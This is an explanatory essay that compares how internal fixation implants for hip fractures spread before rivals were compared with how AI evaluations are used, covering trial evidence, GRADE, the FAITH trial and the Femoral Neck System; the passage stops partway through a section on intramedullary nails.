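# Adopting a method before its rivals are compared: internal fixation of fractures and the evaluation of AI systems

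## Fixation, evaluation and the kinds of evidence behind them

In internal fixation, surgeons hold a broken bone together with implanted metal plates, screws, pins, or rods that run down the hollow centre of a long bone. The idea dates from the mid-nineteenth century, and surgeons made it routine in the mid-twentieth. They now use it every day on older people who have broken a hip in a fall. AI evaluation, a much younger practice, covers any procedure that tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers rely on these tests when deciding whether to release a system and when telling customers and governments how it behaves.

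Internal fixation and AI evaluation both spread before anyone had established which version of each works best. *Metal implants used to fix broken bones in the hip joint*, a 2021 review from Cochrane, an international network that gathers and grades medical trials, covers 38 studies and 8,585 older adults. The reviewers had at best limited confidence in any of the results. Surgeons still have to choose an implant, and AI companies are in a similar position. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe that static benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) still inform decisions about deployment and procurement, even though they are a poor guide to how a system performs in real use. They also think the existing alternatives mostly don't allow systematic assessment. Relatively little research compares one kind of AI test with another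 to see which gives more trustworthy results.

The case for adopting a method before comparing it with its rivals depends a good deal on what is still unknown, and "the evidence is weak" can mean several different things.

### Three things a study can show

A comparison with doing without tests a method against not using it, as when half the participants brush with fluoride toothpaste and the other half with toothpaste that contains none. A head-to-head comparison tests two rival methods on the same task or the same kind of patient, such as strong fluoride toothpaste against weaker. Outcome evidence depends on what the researchers measure. It shows that using a method changes what finally matters, such as walking again or avoiding harm, and not just some intermediate sign.

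The evidence for fluoride in toothpaste is firm, but the evidence for one strength over another is mostly weak. Cochrane's *Fluoride toothpastes of different strengths for preventing tooth decay* found high-certainty evidence, from 55 studies, that 1,000 to 1,250 parts per million of fluoride protects the permanent teeth of children and adolescents better than no fluoride. It also examined 21 pairings of seven concentrations and rated the evidence low for all but five, only three of which compared one strength of fluoride with another.

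Part of the reason is that rival methods that both work tend to differ only slightly in effect, so a head-to-head comparison needs many participants. The reviewers measured effects in standard deviations, that is, relative to how much decay varies from child to child. Fluoride at 1,000 to 1,250 parts per million beat no fluoride by 0.28 of a standard deviation, but 1,450 to 1,500 beat 1,000 to 1,250 by only 0.08. The number of participants a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the difference it has to detect, so detecting the smaller difference takes about twelve times as many children.

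Even a very convincing comparison between using a method and doing without it can lack outcome evidence. Cochrane's *Compression stockings for preventing deep vein thrombosis (DVT) in airline passengers* pooled nine trials with 2,637 passengers. Three passengers who wore the stockings developed a leg clot without symptoms, compared with 47 who did not wear them. The reviewers rated this evidence as high-certainty. But nobody in the trials died, had a clot in the lung, or had a leg clot with symptoms, so the trials cannot show whether stockings prevent any of those things. Showing that would require trials with an enormous number of passengers.

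The same distinctions apply to AI tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is some evidence that testing is better than not testing, although there was no control group and the developers might have caught the problems themselves. These findings have no bearing on whether a different test would have found more. They also don't show how much harm the fixes prevented, since a test, unlike an implant, has an effect only when someone acts on the result.

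### Randomised trials, risk ratios and confidence intervals

Most of the medical evidence above comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. If surgeons chose, they might give one implant to their frailer patients, and a later difference in deaths could then reflect the patients' frailty rather than the implant. With random allocation, any other difference between the groups is due to chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance alone is likely to produce.

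When an event either happens or doesn't, researchers often compare two groups by dividing the risk in one by the risk in the other. If 20 of 200 patients die in the first group and 25 of 200 in the second, the risks are 10% and 12.5% and the risk ratio is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, say that every estimate should come with a measure of its uncertainty, because studies can only estimate the true effect. The usual measure is the 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, describe the interval more loosely as the range within which the true effect plausibly lies, which is good enough for reading a trial.

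A risk ratio alone doesn't tell a patient much. Guyatt and colleagues point out that a ratio of 0.5 could mean a fall from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%, so it helps to multiply the ratio by a baseline risk. Cochrane compares screws with fixed-angle plates, which sit on the outer side of the thigh bone and are joined at a set angle to a screw or pins that run into the head of the bone. For death within twelve months of a hip operation, it reports a risk ratio of 1.04 for screws against plates, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.31. If, for illustration, 200 in every 1,000 patients with plates die within the year, the best estimate for screws is 208, and anything from 166 to 262 is plausible. Screws might therefore prevent as many as 34 deaths per 1,000 patients or cause as many as 62 more.

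### How reviewers grade certainty

GRADE is a system for rating how much readers can trust an estimated effect. More than 100 organisations use it, including the World Health Organization. It rates evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. In Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from studies without randomisation normally starts at low, though reviewers can raise the rating if the effect is large and no obvious bias explains it. Reviewers then consider five reasons for lowering the rating, usually by one level each, or by two if the problem is severe.

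- Risk of bias means flaws in how researchers ran a study. One of the handbook's examples is a trial of back surgery in which the surgeon scored the results on a crude scale, knowing who had had which treatment.
- Inconsistency means that studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness means that the studies answer a neighbouring question. If one trial sets treatment A against a placebo and another does the same for treatment B, the evidence on A against B is indirect. Evidence is also indirect when researchers measure a stand-in for what patients care about, or when only highly trained specialists carried out the procedure.
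- Imprecision means too few patients or events, and therefore a wide confidence interval. As a very rough guide, reviewers worry when the interval for a risk ratio reaches below 0.75 or above 1.25. The hip interval just described does reach above 1.25.
- Publication bias arises because striking results get into print more easily than dull ones. The advice in *Core GRADE 4* (2025) is to be suspicious when a body of evidence consists of small studies with industry funding.

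Reviewers also use GRADE for diagnostic tests. They may grade the evidence on how using a test affects people, or the evidence on how accurate the test is. *Accuracy of epilepsy screening tools in community and primary care settings* plans to grade the accuracy evidence from studies in sub-Saharan Africa.

Each grade applies to one outcome and one question, so the same trials can receive a different grade when the question changes. Guyatt and colleagues illustrate this with steroids for pneumonia. The pooled trials showed 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If reviewers ask whether steroids reduce deaths at all, the interval is precise enough because it excludes zero. If they ask whether steroids save at least 10 lives per 1,000, they lower the grade because the interval includes effects both above and below that threshold.

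### Why "no evidence of a difference" is a weak statement

A risk ratio of 1.04 does not by itself show that screws and plates are equally good. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial whose researchers made this kind of mistake. The trial compared a drug, octreotide, with sclerotherapy, an injection that seals off the vein, in patients with bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited only 100, which gave them a 5% chance of a statistically significant result even if the difference they cared about was real. They found no significant difference and concluded that the two treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

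The mistake can delay good treatments. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five had reached statistical significance on their own, but the pooled trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to recognize the treatment's value because most individual trials had looked like failures.

Around half of scientific papers still report non-significant results as if they showed no effect, according to *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025). Halsey explains that to support a claim of "no difference", researchers must first decide on the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether the whole interval for the difference falls inside that margin. Halsey's invented example compares the heart rates of red deer when walking and when rutting, and treats a difference under 10 beats per minute as trivial. An interval entirely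 between −10 and +10 supports the claim of no meaningful difference. An interval that includes zero but extends past −10 is inconclusive, and the researchers need more data.

By that standard, it is still unclear whether the choice of hip implant affects deaths. With the baseline assumed above, calling screws and plates equivalent would mean treating 62 extra deaths per 1,000 as trivial. The same caution applies to two AI tests that perform equally well on a few dozen cases.

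### AI evaluations and AI audits

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses AI systems or the organisations operating them, and "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as a company's figure for how much computing it used in training. An AI audit is a structured investigation of an AI system or its developer that ends in a finding others rely on, and it can involve both. Brundage and colleagues want a more demanding kind of audit, in which outside auditors with deep access to non-public information examine the company as a whole. They propose four assurance levels, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, and place the best current practice at the first. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

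Evaluations come in several kinds. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In red teaming, people or programs attack a system to make it do something forbidden. Researchers often report the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the forbidden behaviour. Few teams can read every output, so many use a model judge, a language model that scores another AI system's outputs. An auditing agent is an AI agent that questions and inspects another model to find hidden or unwanted behaviour. An uplift trial is a randomised trial that measures how much better people with access to an AI system do at a task than people without it.

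### What makes a test trustworthy

A test is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives the same result. Reliability is harder to achieve with generative AI than with most software because the same input can produce different outputs, so a single run may mislead.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Weidinger and colleagues take "misinformation" as an example. Evaluators can check factual accuracy from a model's outputs alone, but they need studies with people to learn whether people believe the false claims, and studies of the wider systems in which the model operates to learn how the claims spread. A benchmark called "misinformation" that tests only factual accuracy therefore covers only part of its subject. This gap is common. Fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to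 December 2023 took account of how people interact with the system, according to a count that Weidinger and colleagues cite.

To find out how often a test is wrong, evaluators need a reference standard, the best available answer against which to check its verdicts. Suppose a model judge screens 1,000 outputs for faults, and a panel of experts has read the same outputs and found faults in 100 of them. The panel is the reference standard. (The numbers are invented.)

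| | Panel finds a fault | Panel finds no fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the output | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Judge clears the output | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real faults that the test flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of faultless cases that it clears, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. Even at these rates, fewer than half of the judge's 170 flags are correct. If only 10 of 1,000 outputs had a fault, the same judge would raise about 8 correct flags and 99 false ones.

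The figures also depend on the panel's accuracy. If the panel had overlooked 30 real faults, all of them among the 90 apparent false alarms, the judge's true sensitivity would be 85% and its specificity 93%, both higher than the figures calculated from the panel's verdicts.

Comparing two judges head to head means running both on the same outputs against the same reference standard, and even then there may be no overall winner. On these 1,000 outputs, a second judge with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98% would miss 40 faults where the first misses 20, but raise 18 false alarms where the first raises 90. A company screening for mild rudeness might well prefer the second judge, while one screening for instructions on making a weapon would presumably choose the first and pay people to sort through the false alarms.

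## Screws and fixed-angle plates for broken hips

In the 1940s, a patient with a broken leg usually spent several weeks in bed in traction, with wires pulling the bone straight, and often wore a plaster cast as well. Joints stiffened, muscles wasted, and many patients never fully recovered. According to the AO Foundation, a surgeons' organisation that later did much to replace this treatment, the Swiss accident insurer was paying lifelong disability pensions in 1945 to 40% of patients who had broken a shin bone and 70% of those who had broken a thigh bone.

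A few surgeons were already using metal. In 1939 the German surgeon Gerhard Küntscher drove a long nail down the hollow centre of a broken thigh bone, and many of his colleagues reacted with hostility. In Brussels, Robert Danis spent 25 years fixing bones more or less alone and published a textbook on it in 1949. Most surgeons still thought such operations too risky. Joeris, Höglinger and colleagues (2019) explain in *The impact of the AO Foundation on fracture care* that the technique was difficult and that surgeons worried about infection. Unlike plaster, an operation opens the skin over the fracture and can let bacteria into the bone.

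### The AO group and its courses

Maurice Müller, a young Swiss surgeon, visited Danis in March 1950 and gathered a small group of colleagues who shared his interest in how bone heals. According to the AO Foundation, 13 surgeons met at a hotel in Biel on 6 November 1958 and founded the Arbeitsgemeinschaft für Osteosynthesefragen (AO), a working group on internal fixation. Its four main areas of work were instruments, teaching, research and documentation (systematic records of how patients fared).

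Until then, surgeons had improvised with plates, screws and drills that often didn't fit together. The group asked Müller to design a matching set. Surgeons first trained on the complete set at a course in Davos in 1960, according to the AO Foundation's *The history of the AO Instrumentarium*. Anyone who wanted to buy the instruments had to attend an official course.

This rule kept the instruments away from surgeons who had never practised with them, a sensible precaution when results depended so much on technique. It also made the implants harder to judge on their own, because if hospitals with AO equipment got better results than those without it, the training might have been the reason.

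Attendance at the Davos courses grew from 66 at the first one to 530 a year by 1969. By 1994 the AO had taught in 62 countries outside Switzerland, and some countries now require orthopaedic surgeons to take an AO course to qualify as specialists. The group also had a financial interest in the method. Manufacturers paid royalties on the implants it developed, which helped to fund its work. Joeris and colleagues put total sales under the AO's brand, Synthes, at about 55 billion Swiss francs between 1958 and 2017.

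### What persuaded surgeons

The AO's surgeons based their early case on laboratory work and on following up their patients. Their first textbook, published in German in 1963, included pictures of how 188 broken shins had healed after surgeons in the Swiss town of Chur operated on them between December 1961 and April 1962. The English edition left the series out because the American and English partners were worried about it. Pictures like these can show that bones heal well after surgery in expert hands, but not how the same patients would have done in plaster.

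The AO set up a research laboratory in Davos in 1959, and for decades it put more money into work on cells, animals and materials than into studies of patients. In 2013 it still spent about twice as much on laboratory research as on clinical research. Its funding for the two is now nearly equal, which Joeris and colleagues attribute to the rise of evidence-based medicine.

The insurance figures also supported the surgeons' case, but only indirectly. They are good evidence that traction and plaster often failed, but not that surgery would do better, which surgeons disagreed about for years. In Sweden, a 1957 report linked more frequent operations on broken shins to more healing problems, and surgeons there went back to plaster for a while. Another Swedish report in 1959 described few complications and about half the usual hospital stay. Swedish surgeons were still arguing in print in 1973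 about whether to reject the AO's plates for these fractures.

Joeris and colleagues later modelled what would have happened in 17 rich countries if surgeons had gone on treating broken thigh bones, shins and forearms without fixation. They estimated that fixation had saved at least 925 billion francs over 60 years, mostly because people went back to work sooner. The estimated saving for each patient under 65 with a broken thigh bone was 131,000 francs, of which 127,000 came from avoiding lost work. For each patient aged 70 or over with a broken hip, it was only 3,000 francs.

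The model also estimates that fixation prevented 126,000 premature deaths among Americans aged 70 or over in 2001 alone. This seems very high. *Fixation using alternative implants for the treatment of hip fractures (FAITH)* (FAITH Investigators, 2014) reports 293,000 hip fractures a year in the United States. If both figures are roughly right, fixation prevents a premature death in about two of every five patients. The estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions about patients who don't have surgery. The AO paid for part of the study and employed two of its authors.

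### Trials of operating against not operating

Randomised trials give much weaker support for surgery than the model does. In 2008, Helen Handoll and Martyn Parker reviewed the trials comparing surgery with no surgery for broken hips and found only five, with 428 patients in all. Only one, with 23 patients, covered breaks inside the joint capsule, the kind for which surgeons choose between screws and plates. Only one of the five tested a modern surgical technique. Its investigators found no difference in deaths, medical complications or long-term pain, but patients who had surgery left hospital sooner, and their bones were more likely to heal without shortening the leg.

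So for broken hips, even the evidence comparing fixation with no operation is limited. Trials this small could easily miss a worthwhile effect on deaths. Nobody is likely to run a large one now, since few patients or surgeons would accept weeks in bed as the alternative. The case for operating rests mostly on what surgeons saw when patients got out of bed within days, and on the well-known dangers of keeping frail people in bed.

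### What the 2021 Cochrane review found

The Cochrane review covers breaks just below the ball of the hip joint. A break there can cut off the ball's blood supply, and the bone may then die and collapse. In other patients the two parts of the bone never join, or the implant works loose. Any of these problems can require another operation, so researchers often use reoperation as their main measure of success.

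Cancellous screws have a thread that grips the spongy bone inside the ball of the hip joint, and surgeons usually put in three, side by side. They sometimes use smooth pins instead. The most familiar fixed-angle plate is the sliding hip screw, a single thick screw that passes through a plate on the outside of the thigh bone. When the patient puts weight on the leg, the screw slides within the plate and presses the broken surfaces together.

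Laboratory work supports both of the main implants. According to the FAITH Investigators, the sliding hip screw was about twice as strong as screws in loading tests and performed better in weak bone from cadavers. Screws resist twisting better and need a smaller cut. In one small randomised trial, bone scans showed 3.5 times as much blood reaching the ball of the hip joint with screws as with a sliding hip screw. These results concern different ways the repair can fail, so they can't be combined to show which implant will help patients walk better or need fewer operations.

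Cochrane's reviewers looked for seven outcomes. For screws against fixed-angle plates, they found the following.

| Outcome | Studies | Participants | Result, with 95% confidence interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further surgery | 11 | 2,321 | Risk ratio 1.10 (0.95 to 1.26) | Low |
| Death within 12 months | 7 | 1,690 | Risk ratio 1.04 (0.83 to 1.31) | Low |
| Hip function, on a 96-point scale | 2 | 498 | Difference of 3.18 points (0.01 to 6.35) | Low |
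| Quality of life, on a scale where 1 is best and 0 equals death | 2 | 521 | Difference of 0.03 (0.00 to 0.06) | Low |
| Death within four months | 3 | 467 | Little or no difference | Very low |
| Walking with no more than one stick | 1 | 70 | Little or no difference | Very low |
| Daily activities | 0 | 0 | No data | – |
| Delirium | 0 | 0 | No data | – |

(The table has eight rows because the reviewers counted early and later deaths as one outcome.)

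If 20 of every 100 patients with plates need another operation, the best estimate for screws is 22, with an interval from 19 to about 25. Screws might therefore lead to one fewer repeat operation per 100 patients, or about five more. The reviewers concluded that there may be little or no difference. That fits the best estimate, but five extra operations per 100 patients, at the upper end of the interval, would matter a great deal to the people having them.

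The intervals for the differences in hip function and quality of life either barely reach zero or exclude it, so these differences may well be real, but the reviewers judged them too small to be clinically important.

None of the 38 studies reported whether people could wash, dress and look after themselves, or whether they became confused after surgery, which are probably among the first things patients and their families would ask about. Data on walking came from only 70 people in the comparison of screws with plates, and from 112 in the comparison of smooth pins with plates. Every result for smooth pins against plates was of very low certainty.

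### Why the reviewers had so little confidence

The reviewers lowered their grades for imprecision, for flaws in how researchers had run the studies, and for inconsistent results.

The results were imprecise because the 8,585 participants were spread across several different comparisons, and most studies reported only some of the outcomes. The more closely a measure reflects a patient's life after the operation, the fewer patients it tends to cover. Further surgery had data from 2,321 people, quality of life from 521 and walking from 70.

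The flaws in study design matter particularly for reoperation. Six of the 38 studies allocated patients by something predictable, such as date of birth or hospital record number, so a surgeon could work out which implant a patient would get before deciding whether to enrol them. Many of the older studies were reported too poorly for reviewers to tell how well the researchers had guarded against bias. No trial could hide the implant from the surgeon, who often also decides whether a painful hip needs another operation. A surgeon who distrusts screws may well operate again sooner on a hip that has them.

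The reviewers also found differences between studies that they could not explain. Perhaps surgeons in some hospitals were better with one implant, or the patients had different kinds of break. If so, the pooled risk ratio averages over situations in which different implants are better, and a surgeon can't tell which situation applies to the next patient.

Larger trials would cure the imprecision. They would do nothing about surgeons who know which implant they are judging.

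### The FAITH trial

The sliding hip screw dates from 1964, according to *Comparing the Clinical and Radiological Outcome of Femoral Neck System* (Kunwar, Manjhi and colleagues, 2025). The results of FAITH, an international trial designed to settle whether the sliding hip screw was better than cancellous screws, came out in 2017.

Before the investigators planned FAITH, an international survey found that 90% of surgeons preferred cancellous screws for undisplaced breaks, where the two parts of the bone are still lined up. Five small trials, with between 33 and 209 patients each, had compared these screws with sliding hip screws. Their pooled results instead favored sliding hip screws, suggesting that they reduced reoperations by 32%, with an interval from 3% to 53%. This evidence was uncertain, since the FAITH protocol reports that estimate but elsewhere describes the pooled difference as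 not statistically significant.

FAITH was much more careful than most earlier trials of these implants. A central computer allocated the implants, and surgeons had to enter each patient before learning which implant they would use. The investigators recommended that surgeons have done at least 25 such operations. A separate committee reviewed every reoperation over 24 months, although its members could see from the X-rays which implant the patient had.

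The investigators originally wanted 1,500 patients, which would have given them about an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction in reoperations. They later cut the target to 1,000 to finish recruiting in a reasonable time. With 1,000 patients, they had an 86% chance of detecting a 30% reduction, but only a 14.5% chance of detecting a 10% reduction.

*Unsatisfactory Post-operative Imaging Is Predictive of Revision Surgery in Intracapsular Hip Fracture* (Whittaker, Farrow and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the FAITH trial. Within 24 months, 20% of patients with sliding hip screws needed another operation, compared with 22% of those with cancellous screws. The p-value was 0.18, which means that if the implants were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 18% of the time. A fall from 22% to 20% is a relative reduction of 9%. If that is the true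 effect, FAITH was very unlikely from the start to detect it.

FAITH doesn't show that the two implants are equivalent, then. It does make the large benefit suggested by the earlier trials look much less likely. (It is probably also one of the 11 studies in Cochrane's comparison of reoperations, so the two results shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.)

Sliding hip screws appeared to do better in smokers, people with displaced breaks, and people with breaks at the base of the femoral neck, but only the result for smokers was statistically significant. The published protocol specified only one subgroup analysis, comparing displaced with undisplaced breaks. If the implants were equally good in three separate groups, chance would still produce at least one significant result about 14% of the time, and more often if the investigators tested more groups. The finding about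 smokers is worth testing in another trial, but it is weak grounds for choosing an implant.

The surgeon's technique may matter more than the choice of implant. Whittaker and colleagues looked back at 94 patients under 60 in north-east Scotland and asked experienced surgeons to judge the X-rays taken after the operation. Of the patients whose broken bone had been lined up badly, 50% needed another operation, compared with 17.5% of the rest. The choice of implant made no significant difference. Only ten patients had poor alignment, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they fit the AO's early insistence on training.

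### How many patients a clear answer would take

It is possible to work out how large a trial would need to be to tell 20% from 22% reliably. With two equal groups, a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real), the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two reoperation rates. The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For rates of 0.20 and 0.22, the part in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.1716 = 0.3316, and the squared difference is 0.0004. So n is 7.85 × 0.3316 ÷ 0.0004, or about 6,500.

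Such a trial would need about 13,000 patients in total, compared with 8,585 in all 38 studies in the Cochrane review and 1,000 in FAITH's revised plan. It would need still more because many patients are old and ill. In their revised calculation, the FAITH Investigators assumed that 11% of patients would die in the first year and another 12% would be lost to follow-up.

A difference of two percentage points would still be worth knowing about, because in 10,000 patients it would spare 200 a second operation. But a trial on this scale would be expensive and slow, and manufacturers might well have changed the implants before it ended.

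Larger differences are far easier to detect. Surgeons can also treat a broken hip by replacing part or all of the joint. Whittaker and colleagues cite an older Cochrane review in which 40% of patients needed another operation after fixation, against 11% after replacement. By the same formula, a trial would need only about 32 patients per group to detect that difference. British guidelines now recommend replacement for patients over 60 whose broken hips are displaced. For these patients, the choice between fixation and replacement mattered more than the choice between screws and plates, and it was much easier to study because fairly small trials were enough to show the difference.

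### The Femoral Neck System

Surgeons are now adopting another fixed-angle device in much the same way. DePuy Synthes launched the Femoral Neck System in about 2018. It consists of a bolt and an extra screw to stop the ball rotating, both attached to a short plate on the thigh bone. The device is meant to match the stability of a sliding hip screw through a smaller cut. In laboratory tests on cadaver bones before the launch, it was about as stable as a sliding hip screw and more stable than cancellous screws.

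Hospitals in Sheffield and in Ferrara, Italy, were using it by 2019. Most of the early evidence comes from surgeons reviewing their own hospitals' records, which makes the results hard to interpret.

*Clinical application of the femoral neck system* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 patients who had the new device with 22 who had screws at a hospital in Yanbian, China. The implant failed in one patient with the femoral neck system and seven with screws, and the researchers called the device reliable and efficient. But each surgeon had chosen the implant, partly according to what was in stock, and the researchers left out patients who died or dropped out during follow-up, who may have done worst.

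Caldaria, Gambuti and colleagues in Ferrara reported reoperations in 2 of 70 patients with the femoral neck system and 6 of 74 with screws (*Comparison of femoral neck system versus cannulated cancellous screws*, 2024). They concluded that the femoral neck system appeared superior in reoperations, although a gap of four patients could easily be due to chance. They also found better hip function with the system, but surgeons had told those patients to put weight on the leg earlier, which could have improved their recovery whatever implant they had.

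Reoperation rates for the device vary widely between hospitals. The rate was under 3% in Ferrara but 19.4% among 67 patients in Sheffield, according to *Outcomes of Femoral Neck System Procedures in a Major Trauma Centre* (Hall, Baker and Padkin, 2026). About two-thirds of the Sheffield fractures were displaced, while the most common type in Ferrara was undisplaced, and the Ferrara researchers had excluded patients whose bones the surgeon had lined up badly. Because rates for the same device differ this much, it makes little sense to compare one hospital's rate for the device with another hospital's rate for screws.

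### What pooling the studies adds

Reviewers have pooled many of these small studies, but pooling doesn't remove the biases they share. *Femoral neck system vs. cannulated screws*, a review of patients with particularly steep and unstable breaks, covered ten retrospective studies with 557 people in total.

Hansen, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of cancellous screws in a sliding compression configuration*, compared cancellous screws with several kinds of fixed-angle device, including sliding hip screws and the Femoral Neck System, in patients under 70, most of them under 65. They found 23 studies with 1,844 fractures. Only four of the studies were randomised, and none of those tested the Femoral Neck System, for which all the evidence came from retrospective studies in China.

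The conclusion depends on which studies are included. In the randomised trials alone, Hansen and colleagues found no significant differences. When they added the retrospective studies, the fixed-angle devices roughly halved both the risk of implant failure (risk ratio 0.54, interval 0.31 to 0.94) and the risk of any complication.

The randomised trials don't contradict this. Their risk ratio for implant failure was 0.47, slightly more favourable to the fixed-angle devices, but it came from only 143 patients and its interval ran from 0.03 to 6.9, so screws could be far better or far worse. The retrospective estimate is more precise, but surgeons may have picked the newer devices for patients who were already likely to do well. Hansen and colleagues treat the result as some clinical support for the laboratory findings but do not claim that the devices caused the improvement.

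A later review shows that including many more patients can do little to strengthen the evidence. *Comparative efficacy and safety of three internal fixation strategies* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared the Femoral Neck System, sliding hip screws and cancellous screws in a network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons. It covered 55,910 patients, more than six times as many as Cochrane's review. Most of them apparently came from one retrospective study of a patient registry, and the evidence for most comparisons was still of low or very low certainty.

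That registry study strongly influenced the results. With it included, the bone was less likely to fail to heal properly with sliding hip screws than with cancellous screws, but the ball was more likely to die. When Liu and colleagues removed it, both differences stayed in the same direction, but neither was statistically significant. A trade-off between stability and blood supply would fit the laboratory work, but the evidence for it in patients is fragile.

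The Femoral Neck System ranked first in the review for hip function, with an average score 3.79 points higher than cancellous screws on a 100-point scale. Liu and colleagues note that a difference must be about 6 to 10 points to matter to patients, so ranking first here means very little.

### Randomised trials of the new device

Some randomised trials have now appeared. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Femoral neck system versus cannulated screws combined with medial plate*, followed 331 patients aged 18 to 65 for two years. One group was treated with the Femoral Neck System and the other with screws and a plate on the inner side of the bone. Bones healed equally often in both groups. Operations with the Femoral Neck System were shorter and caused less bleeding, and hip function was better at three months, but that advantage didn't last. More patients with the device ended up with the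 neck of the bone at too low an angle. Because no one was treated with screws alone, the trial can't show whether the device is better than the three plain screws most surgeons would otherwise use.

Gupta (2025), in *Dilemma in fixing femur neck fracture*, did compare it with screws alone, in 60 randomised patients. The main outcome was how much the neck of the bone had shortened on X-rays after a year. A trial of 60 people may detect a difference in shortening, which researchers can measure in every patient. It has almost no chance of detecting a realistic difference in reoperations, because if a fifth of the patients needed one, that would be about six people in each group.

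Othman, Khalefa and colleagues randomised 74 young adults in Egypt and found better hip function with a different fixed-angle device, a locking plate, than with screws (*Femoral neck locking plate versus multiple cannulated screws for femoral neck fractures*, 2025). But the five small trials before FAITH had also seemed to favour a plate, and FAITH, a larger trial, found a much smaller difference.

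Hospitals pay much more for the Femoral Neck System than for three screws, and Liu and colleagues found no analysis showing that its benefits justify the price.

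## The switch to intramedullary nails

Surgeons have also changed implants for the other main kind of broken hip, a fracture outside the capsule, the sleeve of tissue around the joint. The sliding hip screw already worked well for these fractures. They made up about 40% of hip fractures in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to a count cited by Lewis, Macey and colleagues (2022) in the Cochrane review *Cephalomedullary nails versus extramedullary implants for extracapsular hip fractures in older adults*. The breaks run through or just below the bony bumps at the top of the thigh bone. They leave the blood supply to the ball of the joint intact, so surgeons can fix most of them rather than replace the joint, according to AANOS's lecture slides *Intertrochanteric Fractures* (2025).

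The main difficulty is holding the bone in place while the patient walks on it. A simple fracture has two parts, which support each other once the surgeon has lined them up. An unstable fracture has extra fragments, or a break that slopes the wrong way, so the implant has to carry more of the weight.

### How each implant carries weight

A sliding hip screw lets the broken surfaces press together, so the bone bears part of the load if enough sound bone remains. Jacob, Desai and Trompeter (2017) explain in *Decision Making in the Management of Extracapsular Fractures of the Proximal Femur* that the device relies on the outer wall of the thigh bone and the bone at its inner back edge. Without that support, the shaft can slide inwards, which slackens the muscles at the side of the hip and makes walking harder.

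To fit a nail, the surgeon pushes a metal rod through the top of the thigh bone into its hollow centre, much as Küntscher did, and then passes a screw through the rod into the ball. The rod lies closer to the hip joint than a plate does, so the patient's weight has less leverage on it. The bending moment M, the turning effect that tends to bend the implant, is the force F multiplied by its distance d from the implant:

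M = F × d

If a nail shortens that distance from 60 to 45 millimetres (invented figures), the same force produces 25% less bending. *Experimental Analysis of a Failed Gamma Nail* reports a 25% to 30% reduction in bending stress for the Gamma nail, the design used in many of the early trials. The top of the rod also blocks the shaft if it starts to slide inwards.

### From 3% to 67% in seven years

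American surgeons took up nails quickly. *Perceptions and Realities for Distal Freehand Interlocking of Intramedullary Nails* (Ostrum, 2015) cites a study by Anglen and Weinstein of candidates taking the second part of the US board examination in orthopaedics. The candidates chose nails for 3% of such fractures in 1999 and 67% in 2006. Most candidates are near the start of their careers, so American surgeons as a whole may have changed more slowly.

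Swedish surgeons increasingly used intramedullary nails for hip fractures. *More intramedullary nails and arthroplasties for treatment of hip fractures in Sweden* (Rogmark, Spetz and Garellick, 2010) used a national register to track the change from 1998 to 2007. Nails rose from 5% to 20% of operations for trochanteric fractures, which pass through the bony bumps at the top of the thighbone, and from 32% to 72% for subtrochanteric fractures, which are just below them. For both types combined, the share rose from 9% to 29%. By 2014 to 2016 it was 60%, according to *Epidemiology, treatment and mortality of trochanteric and subtrochanteric hip fractures* (Mattisson, Bojan and Enocson, 2018), though that paper used a newer register that some hospitals had not yet joined.

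Between 2005 and 2007, surgeons in one Swedish county nailed 3% of breaks through the bumps, while surgeons in another nailed 41%. Patients' bones can hardly differ that much between counties, so local habit seems to have mattered a good deal.

Over the same ten years, Swedish surgeons increased their use of joint replacement from 10% to 52% of hip fractures inside the joint capsule. Rogmark and colleagues note that randomised trials supported this change, but not the switch to nails for fractures through the trochanters, the bony bumps near the top of the thighbone.

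### What the trials showed during the switch

The evidence available at the time mostly favoured the older implant, the sliding hip screw. A 2005 Cochrane review found that nails performed no better and recommended the screws because they caused fewer complications. In 2006 Jones and colleagues pooled 24 studies with 3,279 fractures. According to *Intramedullary Nails Result in More Reoperations Than Sliding Hip Screws* (Matre, Havelin and colleagues, 2012), the pooled results showed more failures and reoperations after nailing, and no advantage for nails even in unstable fractures.

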